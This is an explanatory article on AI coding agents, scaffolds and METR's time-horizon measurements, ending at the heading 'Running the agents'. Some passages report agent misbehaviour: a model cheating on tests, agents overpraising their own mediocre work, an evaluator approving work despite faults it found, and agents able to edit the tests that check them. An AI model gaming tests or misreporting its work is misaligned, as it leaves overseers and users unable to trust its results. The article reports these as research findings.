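# How long a task AI agents can complete alone, and what that implies for the automation of work

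## From a model that answers to an agent that works

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model specifies and returns the results to it, repeating this until the task is done. A person using a chatbot has to act on its answers themselves, whereas an agent can do some of that work. In software engineering, where much of the research on agents takes place, an agent can start from a bug report, search the code, change it, run the tests and return a fix without human help.

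Three questions follow. What does the surrounding software add to an unchanged model? How long a task can an agent finish alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need? And if agents become able to finish longer tasks, how much of the work people do now could be automated, and would that happen gradually or suddenly? Most of the public argument is about the third question, but any answer to it depends heavily on researchers' measurements of task length.

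### One call to a language model

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who works on the coding agent Codex at OpenAI, describes what happens in one call to the model. Software first puts together a prompt, the text the model will respond to. It converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, often a word or a piece of one. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text.

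Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a single call can include. Input and output share this limit, so a very long prompt leaves less room for the answer. The model itself carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the software continues a conversation by resending the earlier exchange with each new message.

A single call can contain a program, but it cannot contain the result of running that program. The model only writes. Some computer has to execute what it wrote, and the output exists only afterwards. A run that *DARS* (2025), a paper on coding agents, reprints shows why this matters. A Python library had a fault in the way it handled lengths of time. A short script passed 345 milliseconds through the library and printed 344. A model answering in one go could suspect a rounding error, propose a repair and predict that the script will now print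 345, but each of these would be a guess. Reasoning for longer before answering may make the guess better, and it still won't produce the number. (Some services make several calls behind what looks to the user like one reply. In that case there is already a small agent at work.)

The remedy is to give the model tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. The prompt lists them alongside the task and describes the input each one needs. Instead of a final answer, the model can then produce a tool call, a structured request to, for example, run a command in a particular folder. The software carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. In Codex, as Bolin explains, this repeats until the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call. Hundreds of tool calls may come before that message. Each one makes the prompt longer, so long runs approach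 the limit of the context window.

The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold, or harness. Bolin uses the word "agent" for the harness alone, but researchers who test agents usually mean the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines the word this way in its account of testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as do Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The wider sense is more useful here because a test score always reflects both the model and its scaffold.

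### A bug fix, step by step

*SWE-agent* (2024), a paper about a scaffold of the same name, describes a run with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that period. Agents now manage much harder work, but the basic cycle is the same. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, describe an agent as choosing an action, executing it through a tool and observing the result, which informs the next action.

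The run concerned Pylint, a program that reads Python code and prints warnings about it. Programmers can give Pylint a list of tags, such as "YES", and get a warning wherever a comment begins with one of them. A user had reported that Pylint ignored tags consisting only of punctuation. With "YES" and "???" both on the list, only "YES" produced a warning.

The scaffold placed this bug report in the prompt, along with an explanation of the available commands and some general advice. The first piece of advice was to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it. In its opening tool calls, the model created a small file called test.py, with one comment for each tag, and ran Pylint on it. Pylint returned one warning, for "YES", which confirmed the report and gave the model a failing test.

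Next the agent searched for the code that handles the option. It got the search command wrong at first, then found the right file. The file contained a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, that required a "word boundary" directly after the tag, which is a point where a letter or digit meets something else. There is one between the S of "YES" and the colon after it, but none between a question mark and a colon, so "???" could never match. The agent changed the pattern to accept any non-word character, or the end of the line, after a tag. It ran Pylint on test.py again and this time got two warnings. It then deleted test.py and submitted the change.

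SWE-agent allows one command per turn, so each of these actions took a separate call to the model, with the previous command's output added to the prompt. Researchers call the full record of such a run a trajectory. Anthropic describes a typical bug fix by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a trajectory of 12 steps, while some other trajectories took more than 100.

The order of the steps also matters. In another run from *SWE-agent*, on a library for sending web requests, the agent edited the code before writing its test script. The script ran without trouble, but the agent had never run it on the faulty code, so the result alone could not show that the edit had made the difference. The repair did turn out to work. In the Pylint run, the agent could compare the results from before and after its edit.

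### Finished and correct

Many scaffolds give the model a special tool for ending the loop. In the scaffold that *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) documents, a call to "submit" stops the loop and sends the listed files to a set of hidden tests. The call also includes a status, in which the agent rates its own work as a success, partial success or failure. The hidden tests are the checker, meaning whatever decides whether a result is acceptable. In other setups, the checker might be another model or a person.

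SWE-bench, the source of the Pylint bug, is a collection of real problem reports from public software projects. Ayyad and colleagues explain that a repair counts as a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. An agent can often be wrong about whether its repair works. On the full SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent ended 1,589 runs by choosing to submit a repair, and 266 of those repairs passed, about one in six. In another 630 runs, the budget ran out and the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed, of which 20 passed. These figures are for an old model, but they show why researchers don't measure agents by how often they report success.

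Checkers also sometimes reject good repairs and accept flawed ones. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes failed because it had patched only a symptom, and at other times because its repair solved the problem but did not match what the hidden tests expected. The Pylint repair passed its tests, but its pattern differs slightly from the one the project's developers chose, and *SWE-agent* notes that it may have side effects that no existing test would catch. An agent with permission to edit files can also edit the tests. The test set-up that Epoch AI, a research group, describes in *SWE-bench Verified* includes an instruction to the model not to do so.

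All of this is easiest to manage where a program can check the work. Kwa and colleagues used only tasks that are scored automatically. Much human work has no automatic scoring, which matters when drawing conclusions about work in general.

### Tasks, jobs and help

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements of agents, treats a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is therefore a thousand one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could take one problem each. Debugging a complicated system can be one long task if each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

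A job is a changing collection of tasks, done by someone who knows the background, talks to colleagues and has some say in what is worth doing. METR points out that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks with a score at the end, so an agent could take over many tasks without taking over a single job. Even if agents took over whole jobs, total employment could stay roughly the same. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when AI might transform the economy, notes that technology has already automated most of the labour people did in 1500, mainly farming, with little or no lasting effect on the share of people who can find work. AI may not follow this precedent, but the precedent shows that automating X% of tasks does not necessarily put X% of people out of work.

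Helping a worker is different from completing a task without one. Cotra thought it likely that models trained on short problems could make more than 5% of economically valuable labour much more efficient or automate it outright. The code-completion tools of 2020, which Cotra judged "a little bit useful", guessed what a programmer was about to type. The programmer still chose the task, ran the code, noticed when the output was wrong and tried something else. An agent that works alone has to do all of this itself.

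Many arrangements fall in between, such as an agent whose repairs a person reviews before accepting them. How much time that saves depends on how long the review takes. A tool that succeeds half the time can be well worth using if its failures are immediately obvious. If finding the failures takes as long as doing the work, the tool saves no time, and if nobody checks, half the results are wrong.

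### Human working time as a yardstick

Saying that agents handle bigger tasks than they used to requires a measure of task size. Counts of steps or tokens are unsuitable because they vary with the agent. The time a skilled person would need is at least independent of the agent, and people who have never seen an agent run can understand it.

The idea has forerunners in two 2020 reports for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Cotra used that work to forecast the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Her forecast relied on a quantity she called the "effective horizon length", which is the average amount of experience, in seconds from the model's point of view, that a model must go through before one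 can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This might be a second for guessing the next word and years for running a company. In Cotra's formula, the computation needed for training is the computation per second of experience, multiplied by the seconds per horizon and the number of horizons the model must go through. A horizon a thousand times longer therefore requires a thousand times as much computation. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. The AI Futures Project says in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that it knows of no earlier discussion of horizons than her report. Her horizon is a property of the training problem, however, and does not directly measure what a finished system can do.

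In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, a writer on AI forecasting, proposed rating finished systems on a scale of human time, rather than treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a line that a system either has or hasn't crossed. If human experts get a fixed time t for each task, a system that outperforms the majority of them on most cognitive tasks counts as a "t-AGI". A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a start-up or writing a large piece of software. A one-year AGI would beat people at more or less everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute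 AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

Ngo's main reason for using time as the scale was that staying coherent over a long stretch is hard for both people and machines. The longer a model works, the further it drifts from situations like those in its training data. Training on long tasks also requires more computation, and it yields less data because each attempt takes longer.

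A reader of the post objected that the kind of work matters more than how long it takes. The reader thought models might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but expected language models never to manage a month of original research on a new type of laser sensor, because it involves building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo conceded that models would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once. He still expected those advances to come closer together than one would think without his framework, and he thought it would be much longer than the objection implied before models could match the summary an expert could write in a month. They disagree about how well the time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for a machine, which is an empirical question.

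Kwa and colleagues, who credit Ngo with the proposal, set out to collect such data for a narrower range of tasks. They timed skilled people mainly on software and machine-learning tasks, rather than on "most cognitive tasks", and then ran agents on the same tasks. They then estimated each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent completes with a given chance of success. It does not measure how long an agent can keep running. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours.

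## What scaffolds and tools add to a model

A time horizon, like a test score, reflects both a model and its scaffold. If the scaffold accounts for much of it, a better scaffold could let an existing model complete longer tasks without new training, and tests with a plain scaffold would understate what the model can do. Researchers can measure the scaffold's effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. They have found effects ranging from no improvement to several times as many solved tasks. The size of the effect depends largely on which of the model's limits a scaffold component removes and whether the model still has that limit.

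### Reasoning between actions

Before 2022, most research treated reasoning in text and choosing actions as separate abilities of language models. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined them by letting a model write a "thought" between actions. A thought adds text to the prompt for the model's next call without affecting the outside world. It might be a plan, a record of completed steps or a guess about where to look next.

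ReAct tested Google's PaLM-540B on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player types commands to do household errands, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The model's weights were unchanged, and its prompt contained a couple of worked examples. When the examples included written thoughts between commands, the model completed 71% of 134 games under the best of six prompts. With the thoughts deleted from the same examples, its best result was 45%. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of the state of the game. In one run it kept issuing commands that assumed a pepper shaker was in a sink when it wasn't. In a simulated online shop, adding thoughts raised the share of correct purchases from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

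Acting can also help reasoning, because the model can look things up. Yao and colleagues examined samples of wrong answers to questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it could also search. But the version with search scored slightly lower overall, 27.4% against 29.4%, because it made more reasoning errors, including getting stuck in a loop of the same thought and search.

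*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation for its gains. It attributes the success in games like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupt the results. The 2022 figures are therefore weak evidence for the value of thoughts in particular. But the loop of acting, reading the result and acting again is still in use. METR uses a simple scaffold called ReAct, and Codex runs a similar loop.

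### Tools and the design of their interface

A model can search, edit and run code through a shell, the text interface programmers use to give a computer commands. *SWE-agent* tested whether commands designed for a model would work better. On a selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% when a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote its repair in one go. It solved 11.0%, about four times as many, with a loop and an ordinary Linux shell, and 18.0% with SWE-agent's own commands.

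SWE-agent's special commands mostly control how much text the agent sees and catch mistakes early. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and when it showed whole files, the score fell from 18.0% to 12.7%. The edit command replaces a numbered range of lines, runs a syntax checker on the result, and discards an invalid edit with an error message. Without that command, the score was 10.3%. The search tool returns a short summary of matches. A version that showed matches one by one, as many editors do for people, led the agent to page through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. That version scored 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no search tool.

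Other designers have gone in the opposite direction. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only one tool, the Bash shell, and leaves it to compose its own commands. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. A newer option lets the model write a small program that calls the tools. OpenAI's announcement of a family of models, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), explains that such a program can filter large intermediate results down to what matters, which saves tokens and calls to the model.

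### Work that outgrows the context window

Scaffolds can keep a long run within the context window in several ways. Trimming removes or shortens old tool results. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary that the model writes. A model can also keep notes in files and read them later. The most drastic method is a reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty window and a handover document from the previous one.

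Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested the same model with two scaffolds. The control scaffold kept the whole conversation in the prompt and stopped the run when it no longer fitted in the context window. The other scaffold began shortening older tool results once the prompt filled half the window, keeping the newest four in full and only the beginning and end of the rest. It also told the model to change approach when the model repeated a failing command. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the control scaffold and 72 with the other. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the results were close. The two changes were tested together, so their effects can't be separated, but the results suggest that they helped mainly by relieving a shortage of space.

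An agent that runs out of space in its context window might have failed the task anyway. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a mid-sized open model on 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which has no context management. Eleven attempts overflowed the window, most of them on tasks that the same model also failed in two scaffolds that compress the history.

Every method of shortening the context discards something, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. Anthropic's hosted service for long runs therefore stores a complete log of events outside the context window, and the scaffold can retrieve any part of it. The service can also recover from crashes. If the scaffold fails, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the machine running the agent's code fails, the model receives an ordinary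 tool error and can request a new machine. A run lasting many hours needs this kind of engineering however good the model is.

### Planners, reviewers and parallel agents

In a simple loop, the scaffold executes the first action the model writes. METR's other main scaffold, Triframe, adds a round of deliberation before each action. As METR describes it, an advisor sub-agent suggests a strategy, several actor sub-agents propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated action.

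A scaffold can also divide a job among several agents. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described one for building complete applications over several hours. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator builds the application one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would, and sends the work back if it falls short of standards that the evaluator and generator agreed on beforehand. The engineer separated building from judging because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment, because in early runs it found real faults but then dismissed them and approved the work.

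The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same request, for a tool to make retro video games, with and without this scaffold. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that the single agent's run took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full scaffold's took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's tool looked reasonable, but characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold's tool also had flaws, including a wall the player couldn't get past, but its games could be played. This is one comparison, judged by the person who built the scaffold, and it doesn't show what the single agent would have produced with $200 to spend on further attempts.

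Sub-agents can save time as well as space in the context window. Each has its own context window and can return a short result, so the main agent doesn't have to read everything the sub-agents read. OpenAI's "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, runs four agents in parallel by default. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI reports 88.8% for one agent and 91.9% with ultra, a reduction in failures of a little over a quarter. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, the score rose from 90.4% to 92.2%. On SEC-Bench Pro, where agents must demonstrate security flaws in complex software, it rose from 71.2% to 74.3%. The earlier model GPT-5.5 had scored 45.8% on SEC-Bench Pro, so the new model added about eight times as many points as the extra agents did.

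OpenAI's charts set scores against elapsed time, and four agents use more tokens than one. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation rather than from dividing the work. (GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tests, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports.)

Adding agents does not ensure that one of them will catch another's mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate each run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often teams of agents correct themselves.

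### The same model in different scaffolds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare such techniques on one scale. It measured each technique by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. The only estimate for agents was a gain of more than 10 on a set of short programming problems, from a method that used about 80 times as much computation to produce each answer. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and did not put much confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a model as useful overall as five times the training computation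 would.

Some newer comparisons also show large gaps between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The paper also cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. These gaps are larger than many of the improvements credited to new models.

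Two problems make such gaps hard to interpret. An agent run twice on the same tasks does not solve the same ones each time. In one study that Liu and Han review, scores from ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points. A poor connection to the benchmark can also lower a scaffold's score. Another study in their review found that one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

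Liu and Han dealt with the first problem by rerunning unchanged set-ups and comparing the effects of other changes with the variation between runs. They put seven models into Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that annotators had judged to take a person over an hour, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning an unchanged scaffold, while changing the model altered 26%. No scaffold led consistently. On a larger set of 445 tasks, averaged over four models, Claude Code, a full commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, which has one tool, differed by only 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

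There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with one model, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a long response hit the length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, though the gap was under 2 points on the larger set. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading picture of OpenCode's general performance.

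*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. It ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share would presumably have been larger with a wider range of models, but the scaffold's share was small even compared with the model's 2.7%.

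The choice of scaffold often affects cost more than success. For one model in Liu and Han's study, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold around the same model changed success by 0 to 8 points and tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Ben Sghaier (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran a fixed model through 35 successive releases of one scaffold. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without a matching improvement in quality.

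### Scaffold gains that move into the model

In 2024, SWE-agent's special commands raised scores by 7 points over a plain shell. In 2026, models do about as well with a plain shell as with Claude Code. One explanation is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds once had to prompt or arrange. The two comparisons used different tasks and models, so they can't establish this on their own.

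The clearest experimental support is in *ReAct* itself. Yao and colleagues compared four methods on the Wikipedia questions, and prompting for thoughts and actions did worst with Google's smaller models. After they trained these models further on 3,000 records of thoughts, actions and results from successful attempts, the same method did best of the four, and the smallest model beat every prompting method applied to a model about eight times its size.

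Anthropic's engineers have found that newer models no longer need some parts of their scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the perceived limit of its context window, so they added context resets. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became what Anthropic called "dead weight". The application-building scaffold also divided work into short stages, which the engineer dropped when Opus 4.6 could stay coherent without them. Liu and Han found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its shell, or going back to a release from a year earlier each changed the number of the 45 hard tasks solved by at most one. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), as Liu and Han summarise it, also finds that capable models do as well with Bash alone, at lower cost.

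A scaffold gain can also disappear without further training. In Lewis's experiment, the model stayed the same, and the gain shrank because the context window grew. Training can tie a model to a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

Parts of Anthropic's scaffold also remained useful. Without the planner, Opus 4.6 started building too soon and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator became an unnecessary expense on work the model could now do reliably alone, but it still caught faults in the hardest parts of a build. The Anthropic engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. If that holds more widely, each new model makes some old scaffolding unnecessary but also makes longer tasks feasible,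 and new scaffolding can help with those. A test of tasks that models already handle well would show little benefit from scaffolds, even if scaffolds helped a lot on longer ones.

### Whether test scaffolds understate what users get

METR takes most of its time-horizon measurements with the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe, which it has not optimised for any particular family of models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models. Many people who work with agents every day therefore suspect that METR's figures are too low. A skilled user may also combine several models, organise a codebase so that agents can navigate it, and give them unrestricted access to the internet.

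In February 2026 METR published a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier, smaller tests of Claude Code and Codex with other models.

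METR checked some ways the test might have been unfair. It looked through runs in which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than its own, and rescored some where the grading program had rejected a correct answer over a stray space or line break. Claude Code's score was still rising as it used up its budget of 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex. The researcher who ran the comparison thought that version might do much better in Codex, but doubted the horizon would more than double.

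METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work, whereas its tests allow no human input. Some transcripts fit this explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it without going back.

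METR's comparison answers the objection about the software better than the one about the skilled user. A user who splits up a project, notices a wrong turn or rejects a bad plan is doing part of the task, and a measure of what agents complete alone should exclude that help. But using several models or preparing the codebase in advance need not involve a person during the run, and METR's comparison did not cover either. The comparison also does not rule out a moderate advantage for the commercial products. Claude Code led another scaffold by 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro when both used Opus 4.5, although that scaffold and the tasks differed from METR's. METR's result does make it unlikely that switching to Claude Code or Codex would, by itself, multiply the measured horizons of these models.

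### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published example of agents working together is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

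In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), agents running on an unreleased model worked in groups, exchanged messages within their group, ran code and read from a stored copy of the internet. Some groups were asked to prove that flows stay smooth, and others to disprove it. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the answer. Along the way, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, on the order of 13 million per agent, which is probably far more than one context window could hold.

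OpenAI's staff also steered the work, though the agents had far more autonomy than a chatbot has. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the prize problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the new result. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

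OpenAI executives put the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. The software developer Simon Willison priced these at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would come to about $6.5 million. OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent, or by the same number of agents with an older model, so there is no way to tell how much of the success came from the new model and how much from the scale and organisation of the search.

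Mathematical proofs suit this kind of search unusually well. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and only one has to succeed. A failed attempt wastes computation but damages nothing outside the run. Mathematicians build long proofs from smaller results, so one group of agents can take up another's partial result and check the argument for itself. The finished proof can also be checked without relying on the judgement of the agents that wrote it. GPT-6 Astra spent a further 17 hours translating this one into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean could not judge which unfinished ideas were worth pursuing, so the agents had to do that themselves during the 88-hour search. Once they had a complete argument, people could use Lean to find out whether it was right without trusting the 10,000 agents or reading their 2.7 million messages.

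## The time horizon and how it is measured

A time horizon refers to the time people need for a task. The Navier–Stokes run lasted about 88 hours and had about 10,000 agents working at once, but neither number is a time horizon, and no person had ever completed the task. To measure an agent's time horizon, researchers need tasks that people can finish, records of how long people take, and a way to convert the agent's successes and failures into a length of time. The best-known procedure is METR's, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in 2025.

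### The exact definition

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines this formally using p(t), the agent's average chance of success on the tasks in a population that take people time t. If p(t) always falls as t rises, the 50% horizon is the only length at which p(t) equals 50%. Horizons for other success rates, such as 80%, are defined the same way.

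A time horizon is defined for a particular set of tasks, so an agent has no single horizon. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon on them does not mean the agent can do half of all intellectual work that takes people two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

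The horizon also differs from the share of tasks an agent can do, which depends on how long the tasks are. An agent with a two-hour horizon would probably complete most five-minute tasks and very few tasks that take people a week. Even at the horizon, the 50% success rate is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

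A time horizon also does not measure how long an agent runs or how many steps it takes. Agents are faster than people partly because they write code more quickly and partly because they need fewer steps. They can often write a program in one attempt where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up.

METR also describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Labour is serial when each part cannot start until earlier parts are done. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not serial, so an agent that solved half of them would have only a one-hour horizon. Searching ten million words for a few facts is not serial either. One person might need months, but many people, or many copies of a model, could each read a small part.

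### The original 170 tasks

Kwa and colleagues took their tasks from three collections. One of them, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Each has written instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. An agent can complete any of them by typing commands in a shell.

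RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each with an eight-hour time limit for people. One is to restore as much performance as possible to a model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) have been shuffled. Another is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

The other 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions or SWAA, take people one to 30 seconds. Each is a single step in a programmer's work, such as choosing which file to open, deciding which team should handle an alert or completing one word of code. Kwa and colleagues wrote them because early models could not complete longer tasks. GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, so scores on those tasks alone could not distinguish it from a weaker model. The team wrote the SWAA tasks before running models on them, to avoid favouring any model.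 It then dropped five of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them.

The paper gives these examples:

| Time people take | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
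| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trades on past data, aiming for a factor of 30, by writing code for a graphics processor |

Kwa and colleagues think a task has to take about an hour before it could be an economically useful project on its own. The shorter tasks are mostly parts of such projects. The collections also have few tasks that take between 30 seconds and four minutes, because SWAA stops at 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes.

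### Timing people

The human times come from over 800 attempts, which METR calls baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. For HCAST, it also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. People succeeded in 286 of the 558 HCAST and RE-Bench attempts that the paper counts, and in 236 of the 249 attempts at the short tasks.

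METR measured human performance differently for each of the three collections. On HCAST, people worked until they reached a target score or gave up. On RE-Bench, they had eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task counts as eight hours long, and METR used the human results to set the pass mark rather than the task length. METR's usual timing set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which would be too much for a three-second task. For SWAA, METR's own staff therefore used a web application that timed only reading the question and answering it.

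If several people succeed at a task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If three people take 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is about 87 because the slowest person pulls it up. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, as they do here, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better than the ordinary average did. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

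METR leaves failed attempts out of the calculation. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise or getting bored. The pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess, or to give up early and move on to a more promising task. Leaving out failures makes the recorded times too short if the people who gave up would have been slow. This matters most for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people and counted failures, they got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because of the same problems with expertise, boredom and pay.

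Researchers estimated the human time for 21 HCAST tasks because they had no usable measurements. The human times also reflect how long a task takes someone who has never seen the project before. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

### Running the agents

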